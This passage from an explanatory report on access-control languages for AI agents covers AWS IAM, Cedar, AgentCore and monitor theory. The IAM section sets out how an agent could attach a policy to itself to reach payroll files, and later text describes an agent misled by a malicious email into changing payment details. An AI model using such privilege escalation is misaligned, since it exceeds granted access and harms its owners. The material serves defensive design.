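Designers of copyable tokens have to limit the damage in other ways. A macaroon can expire within seconds, or require fresh proof from a service that tracks revoked tokens. Each block of a Biscuit has its own revocation identifier, according to the code on docs.rs, so a service can reject one narrowed token and everything derived from it while the original keeps working. AgentCap ties each token to one agent and one session, which makes a stolen copy useless to anyone who cannot pose as that agent, but the gateway then has to know who is asking,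 as it would with a list. The orchestrator can also hold the tokens itself and show the model only their names, so the model cannot leak the tokens.

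## What cloud access policies show about misconfiguration

Cloud providers rent out computers, storage and other services, and each customer writes policies to control who can use them. At Amazon Web Services (AWS), customers write these policies in the language of a service called Identity and Access Management (IAM). The language has been in use for more than a decade, and its engine must make about one billion decisions per second, according to Barnett, D’Antoni and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling the AWS Authorization Engine*. Few rich permission languages have been used on this scale, so IAM's record is good evidence of how organizations cope with one.

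### How AWS evaluates a request

An IAM policy is a list of statements, each of which allows or denies something. Suppose the office keeps its files in S3, the AWS storage service, which groups files into buckets. A simplified statement for the purchasing agent might look like this:

```
Effect:     Allow
Action:     s3:GetObject                        (read a file)
Resource:   arn:aws:s3:::office-files/vendors/*
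Condition:  the request comes from the office's network
```

The asterisk stands for any characters, so the statement covers every file in the `vendors` folder. AWS refuses a request unless some statement allows it. One matching `Deny` overrides any number of matching `Allow` statements, in whatever order they appear. (The account's root user, who has full access from the start, is an exception to the default refusal.)

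AWS (2025) describes six kinds of policy that can affect a single request. Several apply to roles, which are sets of permissions that a person or program can take on temporarily.

| Kind of policy | What it applies to | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Service control policy | Users and roles in an organization's accounts | Limits access |
| Resource control policy | Resources in an organization's accounts | Limits access |
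| Identity-based policy | One user, group or role | Grants or denies access |
| Resource-based policy | One resource, such as a bucket | Grants or denies access |
| Permissions boundary | One user or role | Limits access |
| Session policy | One temporary session | Limits access |

Normally a request needs a grant from an identity-based or resource-based policy and must also fall within every limit that applies, but the exceptions are hard to remember. For example, when a bucket's policy grants access to a role in the same account, the role's permissions boundary still limits that access, but if the policy names one session of the role instead, the boundary has no effect unless it contains an explicit `Deny`. An owner who relies on the boundary could lose its protection because somebody wrote a slightly different name in another policy.

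Requests between accounts follow different rules. In an example from Barnett and colleagues, a role called Ace in account 111 wants to read a bucket called Photo in account 222. AWS refuses if the bucket's policy allows account 111 but Ace has no policy of its own, or if Ace has a policy but the bucket has none. With both policies, Ace can read the bucket even though the bucket's policy doesn't mention Ace, because the bucket's owner has trusted account 111 to decide which of its users and roles get access.

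Even AWS's documentation of its policy rules missed two edge cases. Barnett and colleagues found them by turning the documented rules into a program and comparing its results with those of the real engine on about 1,500 combinations of policies. One case was how `NotPrincipal`, which applies a statement to everyone except the people or programs listed, interacts with permissions boundaries. AWS has since added a warning about that case.

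### A policy that the agent can rewrite

Suppose the owner wants the agent to use everything in the account except the payroll files and writes this:

```
Effect:       Allow
Action:       *
NotResource:  arn:aws:s3:::payroll
              arn:aws:s3:::payroll/*
```

`NotResource` matches everything except the resources listed, which here are the payroll bucket and the files in it. The policy looks as if it protects them, but the agent can get in with three requests:

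1. The agent asks to read a payroll file. No statement allows this, so AWS refuses.
2. The agent asks to attach a new policy to itself that allows it to read payroll files. This request concerns the agent's own identity and not the payroll bucket, so the statement allows it.
3. The agent asks for the payroll file again and gets it.

AWS's *IAM JSON policy elements* warns readers never to use this combination, for the same reason. A statement denying access to the payroll bucket would not be enough, because the agent could remove that statement too. A `Deny` in a service control policy would work, as long as the agent has no access to the account that manages the organization. That account should contain little else, but Datadog's *State of Cloud Security* (2026) found that 14% of organizations run virtual machines in it.

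The owner could instead allow every action except IAM actions by writing `NotAction: iam:*` with `Resource: *`. AWS gives this as an example and warns that such statements may grant more than the author intended. The agent can no longer edit its own policies, but it can now read the payroll files and delete any bucket. If AWS launches a new service, the statement will cover that too. The policy is short, but a reader would need a list of everything AWS offers to know what it allows.

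### What the surveys measured

In 2019 an attacker used a misconfigured firewall at the bank Capital One to obtain temporary credentials for an AWS role. The role could list and read storage buckets, and the attacker copied data about roughly 106 million people. If the role's permissions had been narrower, the attacker could have done much less with the stolen credentials.

Surveys have since found excessive permissions almost everywhere, though the results depend heavily on what the researchers counted. Security Boulevard's *Palo Alto Networks Report Reveals Cloud Security Challenges* (2022) describes an analysis by Palo Alto Networks, a security company, of more than 680,000 identities in 18,000 cloud accounts belonging to 200 organizations. The analysis found that 99% of users, roles, services and resources had excessive permissions, defined as permissions unused for 60 days or more. By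 that definition, an agent that orders toner once a quarter would count as having an excessive permission for part of every quarter. The 99% figure also doesn't measure how much harm the unused permissions could have done.

Datadog, which sells monitoring and security software, used a narrower definition, counting virtual machines whose permissions would give an attacker privileged access or wide access to data. Datadog (2023) found that these made up 23% of machines on AWS and 37% on Google Cloud. In 2024, the figures were just over 18% and 33%. The decline may be real, or it may reflect changes in Datadog's customer base, from which both samples were drawn.

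More recent reports suggest that the problem persists. AWSInsider's *AI-Focused Data Security Report Finds Thousands of Risky AWS Policies Per Account* (2025) describes a study by the security company Varonis that found more than 3,000 over-permissive policies in the average AWS environment. IBM (2026), summarizing its yearly threat report, named misconfigured access controls as the most common entry point in its penetration tests, in which IBM's staff attack an organization's systems to find weaknesses. This finding is not limited to the cloud.

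Tenable's *Cloud and AI Security Risk Report 2026* (2026) found that 18% of organizations had roles with seriously excessive permissions that AWS's AI services could immediately assume. An attacker who took control of an AI service with such a role could do anything the role allows. The figure is based on data from Tenable's own security product.

All five companies sell products or services for the problems they measured, so they benefit from alarming results. Their figures are still good evidence that organizations grant more access than they need to. They are much weaker evidence about whether the permission language is to blame, because a policy can be too broad for several reasons.

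### Rules that people misread

Sometimes the author writes a restriction that does not restrict anything. Backes, Bolignano and colleagues, in *Semantic-based Automated Reasoning for AWS Access Policies using SMT* (2018), give the example of a message queue that should accept messages only from a source called `mytopic`. These two conditions look almost the same:

```
ArnEquals:               aws:sourceArn = mytopic
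ForAllValues:ArnEquals:  aws:sourceArn = mytopic
```

With the first, AWS accepts a message only if it comes from `mytopic`. With the second, AWS checks that every source value in the request equals `mytopic`. If the request contains no source value, the condition counts as true because there is nothing to check. Anyone can therefore send messages to the queue by leaving the source out.

Tenable's *Diving Deeply into IAM Policy Evaluation* describes the same mistake in a storage policy. The policy was supposed to let only one role upload files, but its condition used `ForAllValues`. An anonymous visitor has no role name to compare, so the policy lets the visitor upload files too.

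A simpler language, without `ForAllValues`, `NotAction` and `NotResource`, would prevent many of these mistakes. A policy author would have to list what the agent may do. The lists would be longer and would need updating when the agent's job changed, but an omission would block the agent and somebody would notice.

### Tight rules that nobody writes

In other cases, the language can express a suitable restriction, but the policy's author leaves it out. SC Media's *Vast majority of cloud users have cloud identities that are too permissive* also reports that, in the Palo Alto Networks study, cloud providers' ready-made policies granted 2.5 times as many permissions as policies customers wrote themselves. A ready-made policy has to suit many customers, so it includes permissions that a given customer may not need. But choosing one can be much quicker than working out exactly which actions an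 application uses.

Another example is the data perimeter, a set of rules under which AWS accepts a request only if it comes from a trusted account or network, so that stolen credentials are of little use elsewhere. In November 2026, Datadog reported that 55% of the organizations it studied had one, up from 40% a year earlier. Most attached the rules to individual buckets. Only 2.3% used service control policies and 0.4% used resource control policies, although both can protect many accounts at once.

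Even the 55% may be too high. Datadog counted an organization if any statement in its policies used a condition from a list covering accounts, organizations or networks. It did not test whether the conditions kept anyone out, so it could have counted an organization that had misused `ForAllValues`.

Datadog's 2024 survey found another missing condition in 2% of the roles that companies give outside vendors in their AWS accounts. AWS lets a customer require the vendor to send an identifier, called an External ID, with its requests, but these roles did not require one. A vendor may hold roles for many customers, so without this check, an attacker who signs up with the vendor could get it to use another customer's role, which is the confused deputy problem from Hardy's compiler.

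A simpler language would make this problem worse if it lacked the conditions that a tight rule needs. For example, an organization cannot build a data perimeter if its policies cannot refer to networks or accounts. But some people may leave these conditions out because the language is too hard to learn, and a smaller language might encourage them to write tighter rules. The surveys do not show which effect is larger.

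Better defaults help without requiring policy writers to learn anything. According to *Key learnings from the 2025 State of Cloud Security study* (Tafani-Dereeper, 2025), AWS has blocked public access to new buckets by default since April 2023. Datadog found in 2024 that such a block covered 79% of buckets, up from 73% a year before. But the default does not change older buckets, and adoption had levelled off by 2025.

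Software can also suggest tighter rules. Tafani-Dereeper recommends tools that record which permissions a program uses during development, or compare its permissions with its later activity. These tools may recommend removing a permission that the office needs only once a year, which is also a weakness of the 60-day definition. They could also recommend keeping an unwanted permission if an agent had already misused it.

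### Permissions that add up to more

An author may understand every permission in a policy and still miss what they allow together. Tafani-Dereeper's example is `AWSMarketplaceFullAccess`, a ready-made policy whose name suggests that it is for buying software in AWS's online shop. It also lets its holder start a virtual machine and assign a role to it, because some of the software runs on virtual machines. If the account already contains an administrator role, an attacker could proceed like this:

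1. Start a virtual machine and assign the administrator role to it.
2. Run commands on the machine and collect the role's temporary credentials.
3. Use the credentials to do anything an administrator can do.

Assigning a role this way is called passing it, and many ordinary jobs require it. For example, an office agent that starts a machine to process invoices must give that machine permission to read them. Passing roles is dangerous because the agent can pass a role more powerful than its own.

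A simpler language does not necessarily help here. The problem would be worse if the only permission were "manage virtual machines", with no way to specify which roles the agent may pass. A finer rule could let the agent pass only the invoice role. A language would remove the problem if none of its permissions could be used to obtain others. That is possible for a wallet with a spending cap and a fixed list of vendors, but cloud customers need to create machines, users and roles.

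### Firewall rules and errors

The cloud surveys do not compare simple policies with complex ones, but two older studies of firewalls do. A firewall checks network traffic against a list of rules about which computers may connect and for what purpose. Wool (2004), in *A Quantitative Study of Firewall Configuration Errors*, examined 37 rule sets for one brand of firewall, collected from companies and other organizations in 2000 and 2001. Wool looked for 12 kinds of error, such as allowing any service to enter the network, and measured each rule set's complexity with a formula:

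complexity = rules + objects + interfaces × (interfaces − 1) / 2

Objects are named computers or groups of computers that the rules refer to, and interfaces are the firewall's network connections. The last term counts the pairs of interfaces that traffic could pass between. A firewall with 100 rules, 300 objects and 4 interfaces has a complexity of 100 + 300 + 6 = 406.

More complex rule sets contained more kinds of error. The best-fitting curve was roughly ln(complexity) + 1.5, which gives about 6 errors at a complexity of 100 and 8 at 1,000. Every rule set with three errors or fewer had a complexity below 100, but two of the rule sets below 100 had six or more errors. Almost 80% of the firewalls had a rule that let any service in from outside.

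Wool (2010), in *Trends in Firewall Configuration Errors*, repeated the study with 84 rule sets from two brands, collected between 2003 and 2005, and 36 kinds of error. One brand keeps a single list of rules for all its interfaces, while the other needs a separate list for each, so Wool changed the formula to multiply the first brand's rules by its number of interfaces. The relationship appeared again, with about 14 errors predicted at a complexity of 1,000 and 22 at 10,000.

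Neither sample was random. The organizations were willing to pay for an audit, so they may have had unusually bad or complicated firewalls. Wool also co-founded the company that sold the analysis software. In both studies, Wool counted each kind of error once, however many rules contained it. A longer rule set has more chances to contain each kind at least once, even if its administrator writes each rule just as carefully. The correlation therefore does not prove that complexity makes people more careless or confused.

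Wool's formulas also measure the size of a policy, not the expressiveness of its language. A more expressive language can make a policy smaller, as it did for the ENS endowment's token swaps. Wool's results are a reason to keep each policy short, which might mean choosing a more expressive language. Wool advises installing a new firewall for a new part of the network instead of adding rules to the old one. The equivalent for agents would be a separate small policy for each one, although somebody would still have to check what the agents can do together.

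The first study found an improvement that did not require people to write better rules. A new version of the firewall switched off three risky settings by default and offered a setup program that avoided two more errors. The average number of errors fell from 9.6 with older versions to 7.2 with newer ones. Organizations that upgraded kept their old settings, which probably limited the drop, much as the default for new S3 buckets left old ones unchanged. In the second study, which counted only errors in rules that people had written themselves, newer versions made no significant difference.

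### Turning policies into formulas

AWS's main answer to the difficulty of IAM is a tool called Zelkova, which checks a policy against all possible requests. It translates the policy into a logical formula and passes it to a solver, a program that looks for values that would make a formula true. Backes and colleagues use the example of a university course whose files include an exam and its answers. A lecturer writes a policy that lets everyone read the course files, except that students may not read the answers. As a formula, a request is allowed if:

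```
action is "read"
AND file is in cs240/
AND NOT (reader is a student AND file is cs240/Answer.pdf)
```

One checks whether a stranger can read the answers by adding the conditions that the file is `cs240/Answer.pdf` and that the reader is neither a student nor a teaching assistant. The solver finds that all the conditions can hold at once, so the lecturer's policy lets everyone except the students read the answers. If the conditions could not all hold at once, that would prove that no stranger could read the answers.

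Zelkova can also compare two policies by checking whether one allows any request that the other refuses. An organization can therefore write its general limits as a policy, in the language it already uses, and compare every other policy with it.

Such checks are practical partly because IAM has no loops or arithmetic and nothing changes while AWS evaluates a request. A payment service that supplied the amount and vendor as condition values could use IAM to enforce the office's $200 cap and vendor list. IAM could not add up the week's payments, so the service would have to calculate the total and supply that too. Wildcards such as `*` still make some questions very hard in theory, but Zelkova answered 99% of a sample of one million real questions within 160 milliseconds. It returns "unknown" if the solver runs out of time.

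In 2018, AWS's services and customers ran Zelkova between a few million and tens of millions of times a day. *Zelkova*, the summary of a later talk, reports over a billion solver queries a day. IAM shows that a language can be analysable even though many people find it hard to read. But a tool that answers questions about a policy helps only people who know which questions to ask.

### From "is it correct?" to "who has access?"

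AWS released IAM Access Analyzer in December 2019 for customers who could not write their own questions. Backes, Berrueco and colleagues, in *Stratified Abstraction of Access Control Policies*, explain how it summarizes who has access to a resource. Suppose a policy has three rules:

- Allow requests from network A or network B.
- Allow requests from organization 2.
- Deny requests from network B unless they come from organization 1.

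Access Analyzer starts with the broadest possible summary, "anyone", and uses Zelkova to check whether narrower descriptions would cover everything the policy allows. If they would, it discards the broad description and tests the narrower ones the same way. It ends with three findings: network A has access, organization 2 has access, and organization 1 has access from network B. The owner marks the intended findings and changes the policy to remove the others.

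The findings cover every request the policy allows, but they may also cover some it denies. For instance, the finding "Organization 2 has access" covers requests from network B, which the policy denies. An owner who is happy with all the findings can therefore be sure that the policy allows no access beyond them.

Backes and colleagues randomly sampled 1,387 policies in use. To get difficult cases, they excluded policies with fewer than ten possible findings, which left 165. About 88% of the policies were therefore simple by this measure. Many customers apparently need little of IAM's expressiveness most of the time, though the other 12% could include the policies that protect the most important data. For 64% of the difficult policies, Access Analyzer produced at most a fifth as many findings as were possible. Each finding took less than half a second in all but one case.

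Checking one policy at a time is not enough when several apply. In the example of Ace and the Photo bucket, neither policy alone shows that Ace has access. Barnett and colleagues therefore built a model of how AWS combines policies, which gave the same result as the real engine on all of the roughly 1,500 test cases. It handles about two million requests a week within AWS. In a sample of a million requests, 99% took less than 0.35 seconds. One team at Amazon uses the model before changing its service control policies, to check that the change permits nothing forbidden and blocks nothing the company's applications need. Attacks that pass a powerful role to a new machine are harder to find because the analysis often has to cover relationships between resources in different services, as *Cloud Resource Protection via Automated Security Property Reasoning* notes.

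None of these tools can work out which access the owner intended. *Access Control Verification for Everyone* describes how Access Analyzer leaves this to the customer. A finding such as "Harbour Office can read the vendor register" is equally accurate whether Harbour is a trusted supplier or one the owner stopped using last year. If the owner approved the finding while Harbour was a supplier, the policy won't show that the reason for approving it no longer applies.

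AWS can check for public access without asking the customer whom to trust, but only by using a general definition of "public". *Projective Model Counting for IP Addresses in Access Control* (2024) explains that AWS treats the limited number of accounts, networks and users named in a policy as trusted, and calls the policy public if it grants access to anyone else. This check catches a careless wildcard but not a mistyped account number, because AWS then treats a stranger's account as trusted.

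Checking whether outsiders can get in also misses much of the danger from agents. An agent that follows a malicious email makes requests under its own role, from the usual network, for files it has permission to change. Zelkova could correctly prove that nobody outside the office can edit the vendor register, and the agent could still replace Northside's account number with an attacker's.

AWS built these tools for a language its customers already used. It designed its newer language, Cedar, to allow automatic analysis from the start.

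## Policy languages designed for automatic analysis

Cedar is an open-source language that leaves out features that would make analysis unreliable. Developers can define their own kinds of users, actions and resources, so it also works outside AWS. In *Cedar*, Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues (2024) aimed for a language that was expressive, fast, easy to analyse and able to protect policy authors from mistakes. They acknowledge that expressiveness conflicts with the other three goals.

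### The office's rules in Cedar

A Cedar policy starts with `permit` or `forbid`, followed by who is acting (the principal), the action, the resource, and any further conditions. This policy covers the first two requirements of the office-supplies task:

```
permit (
  principal == Agent::"purchasing",
  action == Action::"pay",
  resource in VendorList::"approved"
)
when { context.amount <= 20000 };
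```

The amount is in cents because Cedar's ordinary numbers are integers. The agent, the vendors and the vendor list are entities, which have types and can have attributes and belong to groups. The payment service supplies this data with the request. When the agent asks to pay Northside Paper $64, Cedar finds Northside in the approved list, checks 6,400 against the limit of 20,000 and allows the payment. A payment to anyone not on the list matches no `permit`, so Cedar refuses it. A matching `forbid` overrides every `permit`, so the owner can suspend a vendor during a dispute by adding one policy.

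Developers can also write a schema, which lists the entity types and the facts that come with each action. A validator then rejects a policy that misspells `amount` or compares it with text.

Attributes help with the fifth requirement, that payment details come only from the vendor register. If the service copies each vendor's account number from the register into the vendor's entity, the owner can add the condition `context.account == resource.account`.

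For the third and fourth requirements, the payment service has to supply the week's spending and purchases, which Cedar does not store:

```
when {
  context.amount <= 20000 &&
  context.spentThisWeek + context.amount <= 50000 &&
  !context.boughtThisWeek.contains(context.item)
};
```

Cedar does the addition and looks up the item, but the service keeps the records and reserves money for unfinished payments.

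The budget rule is safer inside the `permit` than in a separate `forbid`. According to *How We Built Cedar* (2024), Cedar ignores any policy that causes an error during evaluation. Suppose the bookkeeping system is down and a request arrives without `spentThisWeek`. Cedar would ignore a `forbid` that needs this total, and the `permit` would allow the payment. If the `permit` itself needs the total, Cedar ignores the `permit` and refuses the payment. The validator does not prevent this, because its guarantee assumes that requests match the schema.

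### Questions for a solver

Cedar's analysis tools turn a policy into a formula for a solver, as Zelkova does for IAM. In the office's formula, the amount, the vendor, the item and the week's spending are all unknowns. Torlak (2026), in *SymCert*, describes five analyses from a service at AWS. The answer to each question is yes if the solver finds nothing:

| Question | What the solver looks for |
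|---|---|
| Does the policy refuse everything? | A request it allows |
| Does it allow everything? | A request it refuses |
| Does the old version allow everything the new one does? | A request that only the new version allows |
| Are two versions equivalent? | A request on which they differ |
| Do two policies never overlap? | A request that both allow |

AWS gives examples of mistakes that the first two questions catch. One refund policy requires the customer to be both a gold member and a platinum member, so it allows nothing. The author meant "or". A discount policy accepts orders of at least 100 items or fewer than 100, so it allows every order.

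The owner can also ask a more specific question, such as whether the office's policy allows any payment outside the range $0 to $200. The solver could return a payment of −$300, because the policy sets no minimum. If the payment tool accepted that amount and the service added it to the week's total, the agent would have $300 more to spend. A person testing the policy with ordinary orders would probably never try a negative amount.

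### How an extra condition widens a permission

In AWS's main example, a shop's agent may apply a bulk discount to orders of at least 50 items, unless the order contains a limited-edition product. Somebody then adds a condition to the exception:

```
old:  unless { the order contains a limited edition }
new:  unless { the order contains a limited edition
               && quantity > 200 }
```

The new version permits more orders because its exception applies to fewer of them, even though its extra conditions make it look stricter.

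| Order | Old policy | New policy |
|---|---|---|
| 30 ordinary items | Refuse | Refuse |
| 73 ordinary items | Allow | Allow |
| 73 limited-edition items | Refuse | Allow |
| 250 limited-edition items | Refuse | Refuse |

Write q for the quantity and L for "contains a limited edition". The formulas are:

```
old:  q ≥ 50 AND NOT L
new:  q ≥ 50 AND NOT (L AND q > 200)
```

The tool first looks for an order that the old policy allows and the new one refuses. Such an order would have to both lack and contain a limited edition, so none exists. The tool then looks for an order that only the new policy allows, and any limited-edition order of 50 to 200 items qualifies. It therefore reports that the new policy is more permissive for discounts. It reports the refund rule in the same policy file as equivalent.

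The owner still has to decide whether the wider permission is a mistake. A policy can differ from its author's description without any logical fault. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* requires refunds to be "$500 or less" but then tests for `amount < 500`, which refuses a refund of exactly $500. The policy allows some requests and refuses others, so a check for policies that allow everything or refuse everything would miss the error. To catch it, someone would have to write the requirement again, correctly, and compare the two versions.

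### What the proofs cover

Cutler and colleagues prove that Cedar's translation into formulas is sound and complete. Soundness means that if the analysis finds two policies equivalent, no valid request gets different results from them. Completeness means that if it reports a difference, some real request produces that difference. There is a method that always reaches an answer for formulas of this kind, although in practice a solver can still run out of time. According to Torlak, Zelkova's translation is sound but not complete.

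The proof depends on Cedar's limits. For example, the analysis must rule out impossible data, such as a vendor list A that is inside list B while B is inside A. A formula that ruled this out for all possible lists could leave the solver running forever. But a Cedar policy has no loops, so it can examine only a limited number of entities. The analysis only needs to rule out circles among those entities.

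The 2024 proof was done on paper. Torlak, a co-author of the 2024 paper, writes that it provided no way to turn a solver's answer back into valid Cedar data, so nobody could prove a whole analysis complete. SymCert fills this gap, and the proof checker Lean has verified the result. Writing the program took 158 hours, and writing the proofs took 505. The proofs still assume that the solver is correct and that the application supplies well-formed data.

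AWS also tests the engine that makes the actual decisions. Its developers wrote a model of Cedar in Lean and proved that the model denies requests by default and gives `forbid` priority. They compare this model with the production code on random inputs. Torlak (2024), in a talk also titled *Cedar*, reports that this testing had found 26 bugs and that six more had been found through failed proof attempts. The flaws in Alchemy's and Zodiac's modules were also in checking code, which is the kind of code such testing covers.

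When Cutler and colleagues measured the analysis on three example applications, comparing a policy with a rewritten version took 75.1 milliseconds on average. In Torlak's later tests, answering typical questions took under 60 milliseconds. Torlak also found redundant or overlapping policies in three of eight example applications published by Cedar's own developers.

Cutler and colleagues found that Cedar made single decisions 43 to 81 times faster than Rego, a more expressive language, and 29 to 35 times faster than OpenFGA, which bases permissions on relationships. The examples suited Cedar because they relied on groups within groups, which Rego does not support directly. The difference also matters little for agents, because a language model often takes seconds to choose its next action, while Rego's median decision time was at most 0.7 milliseconds in an example modelled on shared documents.

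### Whether a right can ever leak

Cedar's analysis covers every request under a given policy. Saltzer and Schroeder's question about O'Hara was harder because it also concerned who might change the permissions later. In *Protection in Operating Systems* (1976), Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman proved that no program can answer such questions for every system.

Their model is a table with a row for each user or program and a column for each thing it might use. Each cell lists rights, such as "read" or "own". A fixed set of commands can change the table. For example, one might let a file's owner give someone else the right to read it. A command can test whether certain rights are present, add or delete rights, and create or destroy rows and columns. A right *leaks* when a command puts it in a cell that did not contain it. The table is *safe* for a right if no sequence of commands can leak it.

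Harrison and colleagues show that such a system can imitate any Turing machine, a simple model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on an unlimited tape:

1. Each row stands for one cell of the tape, and the right "own" links each row to the next.
2. Other rights stand for the symbol in a cell and for the machine's current state.
3. Each of the machine's rules becomes a command that deletes the old symbol and state and adds the new ones.
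4. When the machine needs more tape, a command creates a new row.

The right that represents the machine's final state leaks exactly when the machine reaches that state. No program can determine, for every Turing machine, whether it will ever reach its final state, so no program can decide safety for every table and set of commands. Tripunitara and Li, in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, found two errors elsewhere in the 1976 paper, but this result still holds.

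Tighter rules make the question decidable, meaning that a program can always find the answer. One such rule limits each command to a single change, but then no command can both create a file and make someone its owner. The question is also decidable if commands cannot create anything, but answering it may take impractically long. The textbook chapter *Foundational Results* mentions a more useful model, also from 1976, in which the time needed grows only in proportion to the size of the system. Harrison and colleagues stress that their theorem does not rule out proving a particular system safe.

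The theorem matters for agents that can create other agents and give them permissions. Cedar could prove that the purchasing agent pays only vendors on the approved list, whatever that list contains, but not who might end up on the list after several agents had delegated their work. For that, the owner needs simple rules about changes, such as barring agents from editing policies and letting them pass on only permissions they already have, so that no agent can create a permission the owner never granted.

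Combinations of permissions can still be a problem under those rules. If one agent passes on the right to pay and another passes on the right to edit the vendor list, a third agent can end up with both. With a fixed set of permissions, the owner can find the worst case by assuming that every agent passes on every permission it is allowed to.

### What Rego and ordinary code add

Rego, the language of the authorization system Open Policy Agent, is based on Datalog, like the language inside Biscuit tokens. A Rego policy can add up a list of payments, whereas a Cedar policy must be given the total. Rego authors can also decide how to resolve conflicts between rules. Cutler and colleagues call this freedom "a blessing but also a curse", because Rego does not define "allow" or "deny", so a reader has to work out what each author meant by them.

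Ordinary program code can do even more, such as fetching a current price from the vendor, reserving the money and saving the new total in one function. But Cutler and colleagues show how easily a programmer can get nested tests wrong, for instance by dropping a "not". An auditor also has to find the permission checks among the rest of the program.

| | Cedar | Rego | Ordinary code |
|---|---|---|---|
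| Add up a list of payments | No | Yes | Yes |
| Save the new total | No | No | Yes |
| Finish on every request | Yes | Yes, but sometimes slowly | Not guaranteed |
| Tell whether two versions are equivalent | Yes | Not in general | Not in general |

The last row shows the main drawback. No program can decide whether two arbitrary Datalog programs are equivalent, and the same is true of ordinary code. An owner who changes a long Rego policy can test it on old requests but may have no way to prove that the change allows nothing new. But a simple Rego policy, such as one that only compares an amount with 200, should be as easy to analyse as its Cedar equivalent if somebody builds the tool.

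For the office, Rego's extra power replaces one outside fact with another, because the policy still needs a trustworthy list of payments.

### Three objections to Cedar

A common complaint is that a Cedar policy cannot fetch data. Cerbos, which sells a competing product, concedes that Cedar leads on formal analysis but promotes a commercial add-on that supplies data when a decision is made. Cedar's defenders can answer that the same inputs always give the same decision, so an auditor can reproduce the decision later. The analysis also holds for any total the application might supply, but it cannot show that the total is correct. The code that supplies the facts is as important to the office as the policy, and Cedar's proofs don't cover that code.

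Expiring permissions are another complaint, which was fair when the 2024 paper came out. That version of Cedar had special types for decimals and internet addresses but none for dates. Cedar has since gained types for dates and durations, with 15 functions, and Torlak's proofs cover them. An owner can now let a permission lapse on 1 January:

```
when { context.now < datetime("2027-01-01") }
```

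A solver could then check that no payment gets through after that date. The application still has to supply the time, and the expired policy stays in the file until somebody removes it. In 2024, Cedar's templates, which let an application reuse a policy for many people, had slots only for the principal and the resource, so giving twenty agents different expiry dates would have required twenty policies or a date stored with each agent. The date functions therefore let a policy state an expiry date but don't solve the problem of managing many temporary permissions.

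Other critics prefer languages based on relationships, such as OpenFGA, which follows the design of Google's Zanzibar system. In OpenFGA, a short definition can let everyone who may view a folder also access the documents inside it. To share a folder, the application records a new relationship without changing the rules. Cutler and colleagues rewrote two OpenFGA examples in Cedar, simplifying one so that each code repository had a single owner. Relationships work well for deciding who may open which document, but a payment cap depends on a number in the request. In the 2024 comparison, Zanzibar and related systems did not support rules about such attributes.

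Most of the evidence on both sides comes from vendors. AWS employees wrote most of the research on Cedar, including the comparison with Rego, and AWS sells services that use Cedar. The proofs are more convincing than the speed tests or the judgments about readability, because Lean checks the proofs and outsiders can inspect the published code.

### How AgentCore checks tool calls

AWS applies Cedar to agents in AgentCore, its service for running them. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) announced the policy feature's full release on 3 March. A gateway between the agent and its tools acts as the reference monitor. For each tool call, it treats the user named in the OAuth token as the principal, the tool as the action and the gateway itself as the resource. The call's arguments go into `context.input`. The office's first two requirements might look like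 this:

```
permit (
  principal is AgentCore::OAuthUser,
  action == AgentCore::Action::"Payments__pay",
  resource == AgentCore::Gateway::"office-gateway"
)
when {
  ["Northside Paper", "Harbour Office"]
    .contains(context.input.vendor) &&
  context.input.amount <= 20000
};
```

The policy lists the vendors by name because AgentCore does not let policy authors define their own entity types. The office's policy therefore cannot refer to the vendor list or the registered account numbers, as it could in ordinary Cedar. AWS limits each policy to 10 KB, which is enough for a few hundred names.

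Outside facts are also harder to add. HKU SPACE's *Secure AI agents with Policy and Lambda interceptors in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* (2026) describes custom code that can add information to a request before the Cedar check. But AWS says that the only part of the context policies can read is `context.input`, plus tool outputs in one special kind of rule. The custom code would probably have to pass the week's total as one of the tool's arguments, overwriting any total the agent had put there. Because of the same restriction, an AWS example that refuses refunds more than 90 days after an order may not work, since it reads the time from `context.system.now`.

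AgentCore also hides tools the agent could never use. When the agent asks for a list of tools, the gateway evaluates the policies with the user and the tool filled in but the arguments left unknown. If the policies would refuse the call whatever the arguments, the gateway leaves the tool off the list. The office's agent would see `pay`, because some payments are allowed, but not a tool for editing the vendor list. AWS says an agent cannot try to call a tool it doesn't know exists. An email could still tell the agent the tool's name, but the gateway would refuse the call.

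When someone attaches a policy to a gateway, AgentCore analyses the whole set of policies and rejects the new policy if it finds a likely mistake. Policy authors can switch this check off. In *I tried incorporating Bedrock Guardrails into AgentCore Policy's Cedar policies*, Jinno (2026) told AgentCore to ignore all findings and added a policy that permits every action, with a `forbid` for violent language. That was a test, but a busy developer could do the same in a real system and lose the protection of default denial.

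Jinno's `forbid` rule used a feature that AWS had added in June. The rule refuses a request when a classifier, a model that scores text, scores it above a set threshold. Jinno sent the same threat in Japanese four times, and the gateway blocked it three times. A solver could prove that the gateway refuses every request that scores above the threshold, but it could not determine which requests will score that high.

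Plain Cedar cannot express this kind of condition. AWS now calls AgentCore's policy language Dogwood. Every valid Cedar policy is also valid in Dogwood, which adds conditions on classifier scores and on earlier events in the same session.

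## Rules that depend on earlier actions and on where data came from

Cedar keeps no records, so a rule that depends on what the agent bought last week works only if the application supplies that information. A monitor with its own memory can apply such a rule directly. *Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) works out what these monitors can enforce in general. Schneider considers a monitor that watches a program run and can stop it before any step, but has no information about what the program will do later or might have done instead.

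### What a monitor can enforce by watching

Schneider proves that every rule such a monitor can enforce is a *safety property*, a rule that some bad thing never happens. Whether a run breaks the rule must depend on that run alone, and the violation must happen at a definite step and be impossible to undo later. "Never pay more than $200" is a safety property, but "Reorder paper eventually" is not, because however long the agent has waited, it could still order later. The monitor can stop the agent from buying paper but cannot make it buy any. Adding a three-day deadline makes the reordering rule a safety property, but the monitor still cannot enforce it, because it cannot stop time from passing.

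Schneider writes enforceable rules as automata, which are diagrams of states with arrows for the permitted steps. The ban on buying the same item twice in a week looks like this for paper:

```
                  buy paper
  not bought  ─────────────────►  bought
      ▲                             │
      └─────────────────────────────┘
              seven days pass
```

All other calls leave the state unchanged. The "bought" state has no arrow for buying paper, so the monitor refuses that call. For 300 products, a single diagram would need 2³⁰⁰ states, one for each possible set of recent purchases. In practice the policy stores the set itself:

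```
buy(item), if item is not in bought  →  add item to bought
seven days since item was bought     →  remove item from bought
```

### Why secrecy needs labels

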